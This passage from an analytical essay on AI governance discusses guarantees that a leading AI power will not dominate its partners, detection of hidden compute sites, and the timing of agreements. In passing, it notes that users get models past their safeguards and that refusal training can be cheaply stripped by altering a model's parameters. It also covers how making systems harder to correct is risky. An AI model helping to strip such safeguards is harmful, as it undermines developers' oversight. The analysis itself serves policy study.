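Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes a later breach very difficult or impossible. The leader could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate others, or systems that have those abilities but won't use them even when ordered to. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, although both sides would try to deceive them. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a particular border is harder to fool, because it only needs to detect its location.

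A guarantee about AI systems faces several obstacles. Users often get today's systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who can alter a model's parameters can cheaply remove its training to refuse. In the formula, *r* is currently small. A system that won't design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that people can turn into weapons, and banning such discoveries would also block useful research. The partner must also be able to verify the guarantee, but the leader will want to hide how its best systems work.

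The partner also has to know that no other systems exist. Running an existing model can take far less hardware than training a new one, so even small hidden sites matter. An unconcealed site equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips stands out in satellite images because of its cooling equipment. The cooling at a site of 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. When owners conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than open research suggests.

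Even a perfect guarantee on today's model would not bind its successors. One answer is to make each system refuse to help build a new one that lacks the same guarantee. If each handover succeeded 95 percent of the time, the guarantee would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. The method is also dangerous because it would deliberately make systems harder to correct, and developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. It could also make bad principles permanent.

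### Agreeing in time

All these arrangements require the leader to agree while others can still hold it to its word. The leader becomes less likely to agree as its prospects improve, because it gains from an equal split only while it has a real chance of losing. In Forethought's model, the side that is ahead has a reason to hold out, and the weaker side loses by waiting. The weaker side can still get an early agreement by offering the stronger side a larger share, because delay shrinks the total gain available to both.

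Agreeing early is hard because many of the tools don't exist yet. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce limits on AI systems could take several years to develop, and they think the United States is very unlikely today to surrender so much control. Officials might also reject untested mechanisms.

Suppose the tools for binding the leader will be ready in four years. If the leader has a 10 percent chance each year of outgrowing its partners, there is a 66 percent chance that they can still bind it by then. If the yearly chance is 40 percent, the partners' chance falls to 13 percent. Giving partners shares in the leading company now, or writing limits on the leader into its constitution, needs no new technology but does need the leader's agreement. Yearly instalments, review dates and chips housed abroad don't need new technology either, so a partner could make them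 a condition of its next delivery.
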